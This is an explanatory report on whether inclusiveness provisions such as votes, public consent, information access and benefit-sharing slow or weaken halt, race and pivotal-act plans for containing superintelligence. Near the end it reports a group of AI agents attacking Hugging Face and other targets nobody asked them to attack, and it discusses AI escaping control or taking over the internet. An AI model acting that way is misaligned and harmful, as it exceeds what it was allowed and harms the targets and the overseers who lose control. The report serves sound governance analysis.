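# Whether inclusiveness provisions would slow or weaken plans for containing AI catastrophe

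## Containment plans, inclusiveness provisions and where they may conflict

A containment plan is a published strategy for preventing a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence by limiting who builds it, how fast they build it, or whether anyone builds it at all. Most of these plans target superintelligence, AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Proponents fear that it could escape human control or give unmatched power to whoever controls it. An inclusiveness provision is a term of a plan that gives people or states outside the deciding group a say, information, or a share of the gains. Examples include a referendum, a seat on a treaty's council, and a promise of cheap computing power to countries that agree not to build dangerous systems.

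Containment seems to depend on speed, secrecy and tight control, while inclusiveness seems to bring delay, openness and the spread of technology. Some writers conclude that a few governments or developers must act first and consult later. Others reply that rules made this way will not last, because the people and states who must obey them never accepted them. A third position is to start with a small founding group and admit others in stages. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly the result of using "inclusion" for several largely unrelated arrangements.

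### Three kinds of plan

A halt plan stops the advance towards superintelligence by enforced agreement. It needs wide coverage, because one capable country that stays outside can carry on building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), argues that a halt must extend to all countries. A halt plan also needs to be quick to revise. Such plans usually cap the computing used to train a model, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetical operation by a computer), because inspectors can find large collections of chips. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computing, so a cap that is safe this year may be too generous in two years. For this reason, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes lowering its suggested cap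 of 10²⁴ FLOP over time. Wide coverage and quick revision conflict if every new member gains the power to delay a change.

In a race plan, a trusted country or developer gets ahead and uses its lead to make AI safe and restrain others. Scher and colleagues count 2024 essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner and by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, among these plans. The leader loses some of its lead whenever it slows down to do safety work, and that lead may be small. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A provision that delayed the leader's work by six months would use up that lead, whereas a public consultation that ran alongside the work need not delay it at all. Sharing know-how with rivals also shortens the lead by helping them catch up.

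A pivotal act is a single decisive action, usually taken with powerful AI, that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online AI safety reference Arbital, uses the term more broadly, for good events that drastically change the situation by securing a good outcome or making one far more likely. Its examples include an AI of limited scope that prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences, and another that copies human researchers into computers and runs them fast enough to give them decades or centuries to work on the safety problem. The disputed cases are the forcible ones, such as sabotaging rivals' data or hardware. These need surprise, because a rival who learns of the plan can harden its defences, hide its chips or strike first. Surprise matters much less for an act that attacks nobody, such as greatly enhancing human intelligence. The distinction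 between pivotal acts and halt plans is also unclear, since Arbital lists a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

### Four provisions

Public consent is approval by the citizens affected, through votes, legislatures, deliberative assemblies or opinion surveys. A plan can have it in one country and lack it everywhere else. Giving more states a vote means giving their governments a say in decisions. Membership alone doesn't guarantee this, since a state can join an agreement and obey its rules without any power to amend them. Access to information ranges from reading test results to walking through a foreign data centre. Benefit-sharing gives other states access to AI services, computing power, technology or income, either in return for restraint or alongside it.

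A plan can adopt some inclusiveness provisions and reject others. The consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. All nations could join, and all signatories would share the benefits. The research would happen in a closed facility, with background checks, compartmentalised work and prison as a possible penalty for disclosure. Even researchers from signatory countries would see results only after vetting, because a technique that makes small, safe models more capable might also make the largest existing models far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that inclusion "may pose a direct tradeoff with security", so they propose broad participation in the moratorium but would restrict who takes part in the most advanced research.

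Votes and benefits are easy to confuse because a government can offer a decision-making seat as a reward. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might distribute the gains from AI, classes seats with significant decision-making power as power-sharing, not benefit-sharing. The difference matters because a country with a share of the income has something to lose by leaving, but only a country with a vote can block an urgent change to the rules.

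Different forms of benefit-sharing carry very different risks. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish three: sharing the resources for developing AI (computing power, data, skilled people, knowledge of training methods), sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the financial proceeds. They also describe the bargain that matters most for containment, in which a state receives benefits only if it complies with safety protocols. In a summary of the work, Clare, Manning and Dennis associate sharing resources with the proliferation of technologies with both civilian and military uses, and say that access to finished systems needs safeguards against malicious use. They give no comparable security warning about sharing money, but note that it faces large practical hurdles and may not satisfy countries that want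 to develop AI themselves.

Sharing information can also benefit the side that shares it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced models, might gain from an international network of such institutes. If the members align their testing methods, companies face fewer conflicting demands, and developers have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. A containment plan can share testing methods and safety standards without releasing the trained model or the details of how to build it.

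### Three harms

Delay is the simplest harm that inclusiveness provisions could cause. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compare two rounds of trade negotiation. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The comparison overstates the effect of adding parties, since the later round also dealt with services and intellectual property. Cihon and colleagues also say that negotiations over a new technology are slow when a few states hold clearly unequal stakes in it, or when some parties know much more than others. Both conditions apply to AI, and would apply even if only five states were negotiating.

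Dilution is the loosening of an agreement's obligations to win more members. Cihon and colleagues describe the underlying choice as one between breadth and depth, and they doubt that a strong central body could have both. Their example is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Negotiators expected trouble getting a demanding treaty through the US Senate, so they settled for a system of pledges and reviews with few legal obligations, which the American president could join without the Senate. The weaker terms applied to every party, and American membership proved temporary anyway. The pressure came mainly from one powerful state's domestic procedure for approving treaties, rather than from many small countries with votes, so a narrow agreement between great powers could be diluted in the same way.

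Leakage, the escape of dangerous capability or secret information through those a plan lets in, is an old problem in arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms agreements is monitoring, which must make a state's arming transparent enough to assure others of its compliance but not so transparent that it threatens the state's security. Where no level of inspection meets both conditions, states reach no deal. An article in the security magazine War on the Rocks applies the argument to AI, where the access that reassures a rival can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit. A narrow plan faces the same problem, because two great powers that distrust each other need intrusive inspection even if nobody else joins.

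The table sets the provisions against the harms. Its entries are judgements from how each provision works, not measurements.

| Provision | Delay | Dilution | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public consent | High: votes and ratification take time | Moderate: negotiators may soften terms to win approval, or to avoid needing it | Low for a halt, whose terms are public anyway; fatal to a pivotal act that needs surprise |
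| A vote for more states | High: more governments can hold out | High: each can ask for exceptions | Low, unless the vote brings access to secrets |
| Access to information | Moderate: parties must agree on what inspectors may see | Low | High for technical secrets; low for safety standards |
| Benefit-sharing | Moderate: the division of gains is one more thing to bargain over | Low: payment can replace a concession on the rules | High for computing power and technology; low for income |

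### Legitimacy and enforceability

Despite these drawbacks, inclusiveness may make a plan more legitimate and therefore more durable. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which means the right to make rules and try to secure compliance by penalizing disobedience or rewarding obedience. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. An institution can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. For example, propaganda can convince people that a ruler has a right to rule when he doesn't, and people may widely distrust an institution that does have that right.

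Buchanan and Keohane argue that a legitimate institution gives those under it "content-independent" reasons to comply. Someone who has agreed to a club's rules, for example, has a reason to follow a particular rule even if she thinks it useless. A halt agreement would depend on such reasons, because governments are bound to disagree with where it sets some threshold or research ban. Buchanan and Keohane add that support may be more stable when it rests on more than self-interest and fear, since interests change and threats lose their credibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber similarly thought that faith in a social order produces more stable behaviour than self-interest or habit does. These arguments give reason to expect that legitimacy would make compliance more stable, but they don't establish by how much.

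Wider participation does not automatically give an institution the right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that the consent of states is enough, because many states are undemocratic and violate the rights of their own citizens. Giving votes to fifty more governments could therefore leave an agreement no more legitimate in the normative sense. They also reject as unrealistic the demand that international institutions meet the democratic standards people now apply to states. An institution can also be legitimate without being fully just. They argue that withholding support from every institution that falls short of justice would be self-defeating, because progress towards justice requires effective institutions.

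Enforceability is the degree to which the parties to a rule can detect, deter and stop violations without an unacceptable burden. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of discovery will not deter a potential cheat unless he fears consequences that outweigh his gains. He considered four possible consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the balance that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go beyond restoring that balance. Let *g* be the gain from cheating, *d* the chance of detection and *c* the loss that follows detection. If the cheat keeps the gain either way, deterrence requires *d* × *c* > *g*. With an even chance of detection, the loss must be more than twice the gain.

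In AI the gain could be enormous. War on the Rocks notes that some arms agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race for a possibly lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint. Belief in a rule's legitimacy might help with both *d* and *c*, if it makes insiders more willing to report cheating and other governments more willing to join in a penalty. A state that has not joined (a non-party) is harder to deal with because it never accepted the rule and may see any penalty as an attack.

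### The transformative technology trilemma

The best-known general statement of the conflict comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, which Siddarth, Huang and Wang launched in 2023 to develop new ways of governing technology. Its founding whitepaper describes a "transformative technology trilemma" between progress (advancing what the technology can do), participation (public input and self-determination) and safety (avoiding disproportionate risks). People who think about such technologies fall into camps, each assuming that it must give up one of these goals to keep the other two. The whitepaper describes a failure mode that results from each choice.

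"Capitalist acceleration" gives up safety for progress. People still participate in a basic way, through their choices as consumers and investors. This approach funds real advances such as gene editing, but it also lets risk multiply, for instance if start-ups use the same tools to alter pathogens. "Authoritarian technocracy" gives up participation for safety. Its supporters think only a few trusted bodies can safely develop the technology, and that the public is too slow or decides badly. Central planners take risk seriously and can coordinate a response, but they work with poor information, and the approach is unjust and illegitimate. "Shared stagnation" gives up progress for participation. It spreads power and protects people from some harms, but it neglects useful technology and undervalues large-scale coordination.

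Containment plans do not fit neatly into these camps. A halt plan deliberately gives up progress towards superintelligence, so the remaining choice is how much participation to include in the pursuit of safety. Race plans combine the speed of the first camp with the small trusted group of the second, while a forcible pivotal act is close to pure technocracy.

The whitepaper mainly argues that the camps accept these trade-offs too readily. It proposes a "fourth path" that serves all three goals, and says that any necessary trade-off should be based on actual outcomes and good information about what people want, not on prior assumptions. It offers little evidence that the fourth path exists. The whitepaper is a programme of research, and its working example, the use of the online discussion tool Pol.is in Taiwan to find points of broad agreement for legislation, involved no military secrets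 and no rival months behind. Its demand for evidence is still sound and applies to both sides, so nobody should assume that participation has no downsides or that it always reduces safety.

The whitepaper cites China's zero-Covid policy, with the protests against it and its abrupt reversal, as an example of the risks of illegitimacy. The policy took effect quickly but did not last. The protests were not the only cause, since a more contagious variant of the virus had also made the policy much harder to keep up. A test of how inclusiveness provisions affect containment plans would have to measure both speed and durability, because a plan against catastrophe needs both.

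### Two chances multiplied

That gives a frame for the whole question:

**chance of success = chance the plan takes effect in time × chance it then holds**

A plan takes effect "in time" if it does so before anyone builds the dangerous system. It "holds" if it keeps working for as long as the danger lasts, and the chance of holding is conditional on the plan having taken effect. Delay lowers the chance that a plan takes effect in time. Dilution mostly lowers the chance that it holds, since an agreement full of exceptions may let someone build the system legally. Leakage can lower either chance, by helping a rival finish the system before the plan starts or helping a cheat break the plan afterwards. If legitimacy in the sociological sense improves compliance, it raises the chance that the plan holds.

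Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, split the problem at a similar point. In his model, states first bargain over the terms of a deal, and each may hold out for better ones. They then enforce the deal in a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating in any one round, although both do better if neither cheats. Earlier theorists had argued that cooperation is more likely when states care a good deal about the future, because the threat of later retaliation deters cheating. Fearon agreed about enforcement but found the opposite effect on bargaining. The longer a deal will last, the more its exact terms are worth, and the more reason each state has to delay in the hope of better ones. A halt meant to last for decades has this problem even with two members. Estimates of the chance of reaching a deal and the chance that it holds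 therefore cannot assume that a change to one leaves the other unchanged.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a few governments quickly and privately draw up a narrow plan. It has a 0.6 chance of taking effect in time and, if it does, a 0.5 chance of holding, so its chance of success is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. An inclusive version takes longer, which lowers its chance of taking effect in time to 0.4, but more states and citizens accept it, which raises its chance of holding to 0.8. Its chance of success is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, slightly higher than the narrow plan's, although it is more likely to come too late.

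The break-even condition follows directly. Write *E* for the chance of taking effect in time and *H* for the chance of holding. The inclusive plan is better when

***H*(inclusive) ÷ *H*(narrow) > *E*(narrow) ÷ *E*(inclusive)**

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, so inclusiveness must raise the chance of holding from 0.5 to above 0.75. A chance of 0.8 would be enough, but at 0.7 the inclusive plan would score 0.28, below the narrow plan's 0.30. If the narrow plan already had a 0.7 chance of holding, the inclusive plan would need a chance above 1.05, which is impossible, so greater legitimacy could not make up for the lost time. Inclusiveness can therefore help most where a narrow plan would be fragile, and least where the deadline is close and the narrow plan would probably last.

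The formula treats all failures as equally bad, but a botched act of sabotage might start a war, while a treaty that arrives late may do no harm of its own. It also counts a plan as a success if it prevents the catastrophe through permanent tyranny, so normative legitimacy needs to be judged separately.

A plan could also include only some of the four provisions, since each has its own effect on *E* and *H*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the narrow group adds only a share of the income for states that comply, and that this lowers the plan's chance of taking effect in time from 0.6 to 0.58 but raises its chance of holding from 0.5 to 0.6. The chance that it does both is then about 0.35, higher than for either the closed plan or the fully inclusive one.

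## The case for letting a few governments run a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, has made an unusually detailed case for letting a few governments control a halt. In November 2025, its researchers Scher and colleagues published a proposed halt agreement, with fifteen articles of treaty text and commentary. They want every country to join the agreement but very few to make the decisions.

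### A council of two

Under the draft, an Executive Council sets policy, adopts the budget and approves short-notice inspections of suspected sites. It also appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips and checks training runs. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China. Both must agree before it acts, and either can veto a decision of the technical body. They may admit others, and Scher and colleagues expect that states with significant power or leverage over AI could get seats. But MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" American and Chinese.

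The remaining members have no vote, but they can recommend amendments, which the Council may ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. Each sends a representative to the division that interprets the research bans, and the Council may invite some of these members to its debates. An amendment binds all members as soon as the United States and China agree on it.

Scher and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that rules can respond faster when fewer parties have to agree to a change. They note that neither the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, nor the Outer Space Treaty has ever been amended. They also argue that no halt can work without both the United States and China, because those two countries lead AI development, and the voting rules reflect that. This argument from power would favour a two-member council even if a larger one were just as quick.

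### Limits that go out of date

The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must hand over its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, whatever country it is in. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models.

Scher and colleagues set the upper limit low to leave a margin of safety, because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system and training methods keep improving. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP.

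Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the chips are. The draft therefore requires governments to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a hidden cluster of the permitted size could train a small model, but training a prohibited one would be impractically slow.

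These numbers are based on the training methods of 2025. If methods improve and waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can immediately change the FLOP limits, the permitted cluster size and the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

### What a year of delay costs

Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If nothing slows that trend, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks at the same rate. After *t* years:

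**chips to watch = 16 ÷ 3ᵗ**

That is about 5 chips after one year and 2 after two. Five chips could then do what 16 could do at the start.

Small clusters are also much harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day of the agreement, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to register everything above 16, but the appendix on finding chips lists the second year for the smallest of these clusters and "Never" for single chips. If governments started a year late, they would be looking for clusters of 5 chips with methods that may take two years to find clusters of 16.

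Newer estimates mostly suggest a faster decline. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compared models from 2023 to 2025 and found a yearly decline by a factor of 16 to 60, depending on how one combines trends across ability levels. It forecast a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The evidence for all these figures is weak because developers often don't publish how much computing they used, and researchers end up fitting trend lines to a handful of models.

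The permitted cluster may not have to shrink as fast as the headline rates imply, because efficiency gains may be smaller in smaller training runs. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023 came from two changes that help more in larger runs. Developers replaced an older network design with the transformer, and they rebalanced model size against the amount of training data. Epoch AI calculates that these results imply the compute needed would fall 2.23-fold a year for runs of about 10²³ FLOP, but the results come from experiments at least five orders of magnitude smaller.

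The table applies the same formula to each rate.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Chips to watch after one year | After two years | Time until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23× (Epoch AI's reading of the scale-dependent gains) | 7 | 3 | 3½ years |
| 3× (Scher and colleagues) | 5 | 2 | 2½ years |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.6 | 0.2 | 14 months |
| 20× (MIRI's forecast) | 0.8 | 0.04 | 11 months |
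| 60× (MIRI's high figure) | 0.3 | under 0.01 | 8 months |

At the higher rates, monitoring chips soon stops being practical. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. If the computing needed fell twentyfold each year, home computers would be powerful enough to need monitoring in roughly 16 to 20 months, and no voting rule would let governments revise the limits quickly enough. For this reason the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI cheaper to train or more capable. If the ban worked, the yearly fall would be much smaller than in the table, and the limits would need only occasional revision. It may not work perfectly, because developers can also save computing by training a small model to imitate a larger one. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, the imitation kept 97% of the original's capabilities for about 3% of the computing.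 The draft leaves existing models in use, so developers would still have many to imitate.

The most harmful delay is therefore the one before the agreement takes effect, when no ban restrains research. During six extra months of negotiation, the cluster to be watched would shrink from 16 chips to about 9 at the threefold rate, and to fewer than 4 at the twentyfold rate. A thirty-day delay in revising a limit matters less, because the computing needed would fall by only about 9% at the threefold rate and 22% at the twentyfold rate.

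Tighter limits also can't undo a late start. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a trained model. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to monitor how people use chips as well as how they train new models, even in clusters too small to matter for training.

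### Whether quick revision needs a small council

Another version of the treaty has much wider representation. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for a halt. The draft has the same 16-chip limit, but every member has a vote in a conference that meets at least once a year. A council of 15 handles more urgent business. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five seats, and the conference elects the other ten members, with a fair spread of regions. No member has a veto, and most decisions need a simple majority.

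This version gives the Director-General the same power to change limits for thirty days. When the change comes before the council, members have 24 hours to seek consensus before a majority vote decides it, so fifteen governments could confirm an urgent change in about a day. Some technical details would take longer to change because the full conference must approve revisions to the annexes. But emergency revisions are fast because an official has delegated power and the vote has a deadline, and a treaty with many members can provide both.

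The larger council might even be more reliable in an emergency. In the two-member version, a tighter limit lapses after thirty days if either government withholds approval, perhaps because of a dispute over Taiwan or to extract a concession on trade. Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as protection against pressure to relax the rules. It does stop either country from raising a limit alone, but it also lets either country keep an outdated limit in place. As training methods improve, an unchanged limit allows more capable models, so deadlock has the same effect as relaxing the rules.

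Majority voting has its own drawbacks. A majority could raise a limit as easily as lower it, and could outvote the United States or China on rules that bind their own companies. Either country might refuse to sign for that reason, and a halt would be impossible unless both signed.

Other halt plans divide the decisions differently. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes strict oversight of development above a computing threshold, with a network of national AI safety institutes empowered to pause a project whose risks they judge unacceptable. These technical agencies would make the urgent decisions, so governments would not have to vote on each case. *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, starts with national action. In its "Phase 0", countries immediately adopt their own laws and institutions, meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, without waiting for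 a global vote. International institutions follow in "Phase 1". But national laws restrain only the countries that pass them, and developers elsewhere could soon catch up.

These alternatives weaken the claim that only a very small council can revise the rules in time, but not the claim that two governments can conclude an agreement sooner than fifteen or 193. The second claim matters more because of the chip arithmetic.

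### Enforcing rules on states that had no vote

A halt that began with two countries would still have to restrain all the others. Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, an agreement between the United States and China would fail once the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. Their draft therefore contains increasingly severe measures.

When one member suspects another, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the member to give up hardware or call for sanctions. Credible evidence that any state, member or not, is working towards superintelligence permits trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, or in an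 emergency, any member may sabotage computer systems, seize chips or bomb data centres. It must publish its reasons and stop when the threat ends, and the Council reviews the case.

A government that owns a few hundred AI chips and thinks the danger is exaggerated has no vote at any point. If it joins, the United States and China can shrink its permitted clusters without its agreement. If it stays out, members will normally refuse to sell it chips, and it may face sanctions or sabotage if it builds its own. If it joins and later leaves, it must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it remains open to attack afterwards.

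The founders would be in a better position. A short-notice inspection needs the consent of the whole Council, so each founder could block an inspection of its own sites. Each could still watch the other with satellites and spies, and both would receive everything the technical body learns. Other members have no right to that information, so they would have to trust that the two strongest AI powers were restraining each other.

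Precedent gives limited support for enforcement against states that never joined a treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions and strikes against Iran's nuclear programme and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but both countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea left the treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The draft also has members promise not to retaliate against justified protective action, but a nuclear-armed state outside the agreement would not have made that promise.

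MIRI answers that if superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, a halt protects the citizens of countries without a vote as much as those of the founders. Scher and colleagues expect other governments to join once they understand this, and rely on American and Chinese influence, benefits for members and sanctions for holdouts to persuade the reluctant ones. MIRI adds that frightened states might attack AI projects even without an agreement, and that a treaty gives them alternatives such as inspections and dispute procedures. An excluded country might well be safer under published limits on force than under none, though it would have had no say in them.

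This answer assumes governments agree that AI might cause human extinction, and that the chance is high enough to justify giving up further advances, possibly for decades, and using force against those who refuse. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance should be enough. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. They acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

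MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly, for instance after a crisis or a near miss. It would have to appear in both founding countries, the United States and China, at about the same time. In July 2026 all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for a first global dialogue on AI governance, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the two governments as moving further apart.

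The appeal to shared danger also weakens the argument for withholding votes. If nearly all governments came to fear superintelligence as much as MIRI does, most would vote for strict limits, so giving them votes would be less risky. If many remained unconvinced, their votes could weaken the halt, but they wouldn't join out of fear either, and the founders would have to pressure them. A small council makes most sense in an intermediate case, where governments agree that a halt is necessary but would spend months bargaining over its terms.

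The founders' influence is uncertain too. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, says a halt could plausibly be based on an American-Chinese deal because each country could bring in its allies. He warns that this would become harder if more countries developed advanced AI or fewer aligned themselves with either power. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is already growing quickly. Leaders might also be unwilling to commit to military action, although Barnett thinks those worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules abroad. His argument is more plausible for action against a small, isolated state than against an ally or a nuclear power.

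## The case for speed and secrecy in race and pivotal-act plans

A halt fails if either the United States or China refuses to sign. People who favour a race plan expect a refusal, so they look for a way to make AI safe without their rival's agreement. A pivotal act needs even less cooperation, since a single developer could carry it out. In both cases the leader must finish before others can match or stop it, so it has reason to fear delay and disclosure.

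### How a lead buys time

Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are both close to superintelligence. If neither is ahead, the careful one will fall behind if it stops to test its systems. With a nine-month lead, it can stop for six months and still finish first, then use its AI to defend against the careless developer or restrain it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that every month of lead would matter for safety. He worried that in a close race through an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, each side would drop its precautions for fear that the other was about to win. A country with a comfortable lead could use part of it for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

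In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed a similar plan, which he called an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to a growing group of countries that supported it, until the remaining rivals were better off accepting the same deal. This race plan therefore includes benefit-sharing, but the coalition sets the terms, and the countries that receive the benefits have no say in whether the race takes place.

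In a newspaper article published shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, Amodei (2025) urged the United States to combine faster AI development with strong export controls. He later told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that a country two years ahead could spend six months on safety and still be eighteen months in front.

### What consultation and openness would cost

A simple formula combines the cost of stopping work with the cost of helping rivals catch up. Let *L* be the lead in months, *s* the months for which the leader stops, and *f* the fraction of the gap that rivals close by using what they learn from it. Then:

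**lead left = *L* × (1 − *f*) − *s***

Suppose a developer leads its rivals by nine months. If it stops work for three months to consult the public, it has six months left. If it keeps working but publishes methods that let rivals close two-thirds of the gap, it has three left. If it does both, it has none. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a developer whose lead would survive either consultation or publication might lose it by doing both.

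Consultation can also increase *f*. Legislators cannot easily judge whether a developer should go ahead without knowing how capable its systems are and how soon it expects to finish, and a rival would like to know the same things. Consulting only on general goals, such as what risk people will accept or how to divide the gains, reveals much less, but the public then has to trust the developer's account of its progress.

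Published research saves rivals from repeating failed experiments, but releasing a model's weights, the numbers that store everything it learned in training, gives away far more. Anyone with a copy can run the model, train it further to remove its safeguards, and keep it even if the developer changes its mind about the release. For that model, *f* is close to 1. The developer keeps only whatever advantage it gets from its unreleased models and the chips that run them.

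Some people who want to win the race still favour open weights. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that one way to win is to own the free model that everyone else builds on. He notes that users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months, and worries that China is gaining leverage over developing countries as a result. Releasing open weights could be a good way to win customers and influence, but it doesn't give anyone time to make superintelligence safe, which is the purpose of the lead in a race plan.

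### Whether the lead is large enough

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. But Scher and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, half the shortest delay Amodei hopes for. According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. To get a year or two, they would have to increase their lead or reach an agreement with China.

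In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. Because the American lead is far shorter than that, he concludes that international coordination is probably necessary. If he is right, saving a few weeks by skipping consultation would not give a race plan enough time.

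In *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026), Anthropic argues that the lead could grow. It says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should stop helping China catch up. It expects that the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act quickly, and thinks this would also improve the chances of cooperating with China on safety. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the assumption that everything will be decided within about two years, and points out that Amodei published a similar warning in January 2025.

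The paper also gives reasons why the present lead is so small. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that the paper cites an estimate that Huawei would have only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. Anthropic believes Chinese developers stay close anyway because they smuggle chips, rent computing power in foreign data centres and train their own models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. These are all forms of leakage, and none of them came from giving foreign governments a vote or asking the public for its opinion.

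Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that months of research are the wrong way to measure the effect of a pause. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because extra chips don't speed up research in proportion, he estimates that the American developer's research would be perhaps 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally capable AI. At that rate it would gain 0.9 months on its rival each month and could win back six months of lost lead in a little under seven, so the loss from a pause need not be permanent.

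But the calculation works only if the leader can keep its secrets. Parrack warns that China could wipe out much or all of the lead overnight by stealing model weights or copying research methods, and that American companies are not on course to secure themselves against a foreign state. He recommends slowing down partly to give them time to do so. A developer therefore has to give up some speed to protect its secrets, though race plans usually treat the two as going together. Parrack adds that haste can also cause delay, reporting that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

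### Amodei's proposal for a slower race

By September 2026 Amodei had concluded, for two reasons, that leading the race was not enough. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. A large group of OpenAI's AI agents had also attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

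Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need their governments' support, because some forms of coordination raise legal problems.
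3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

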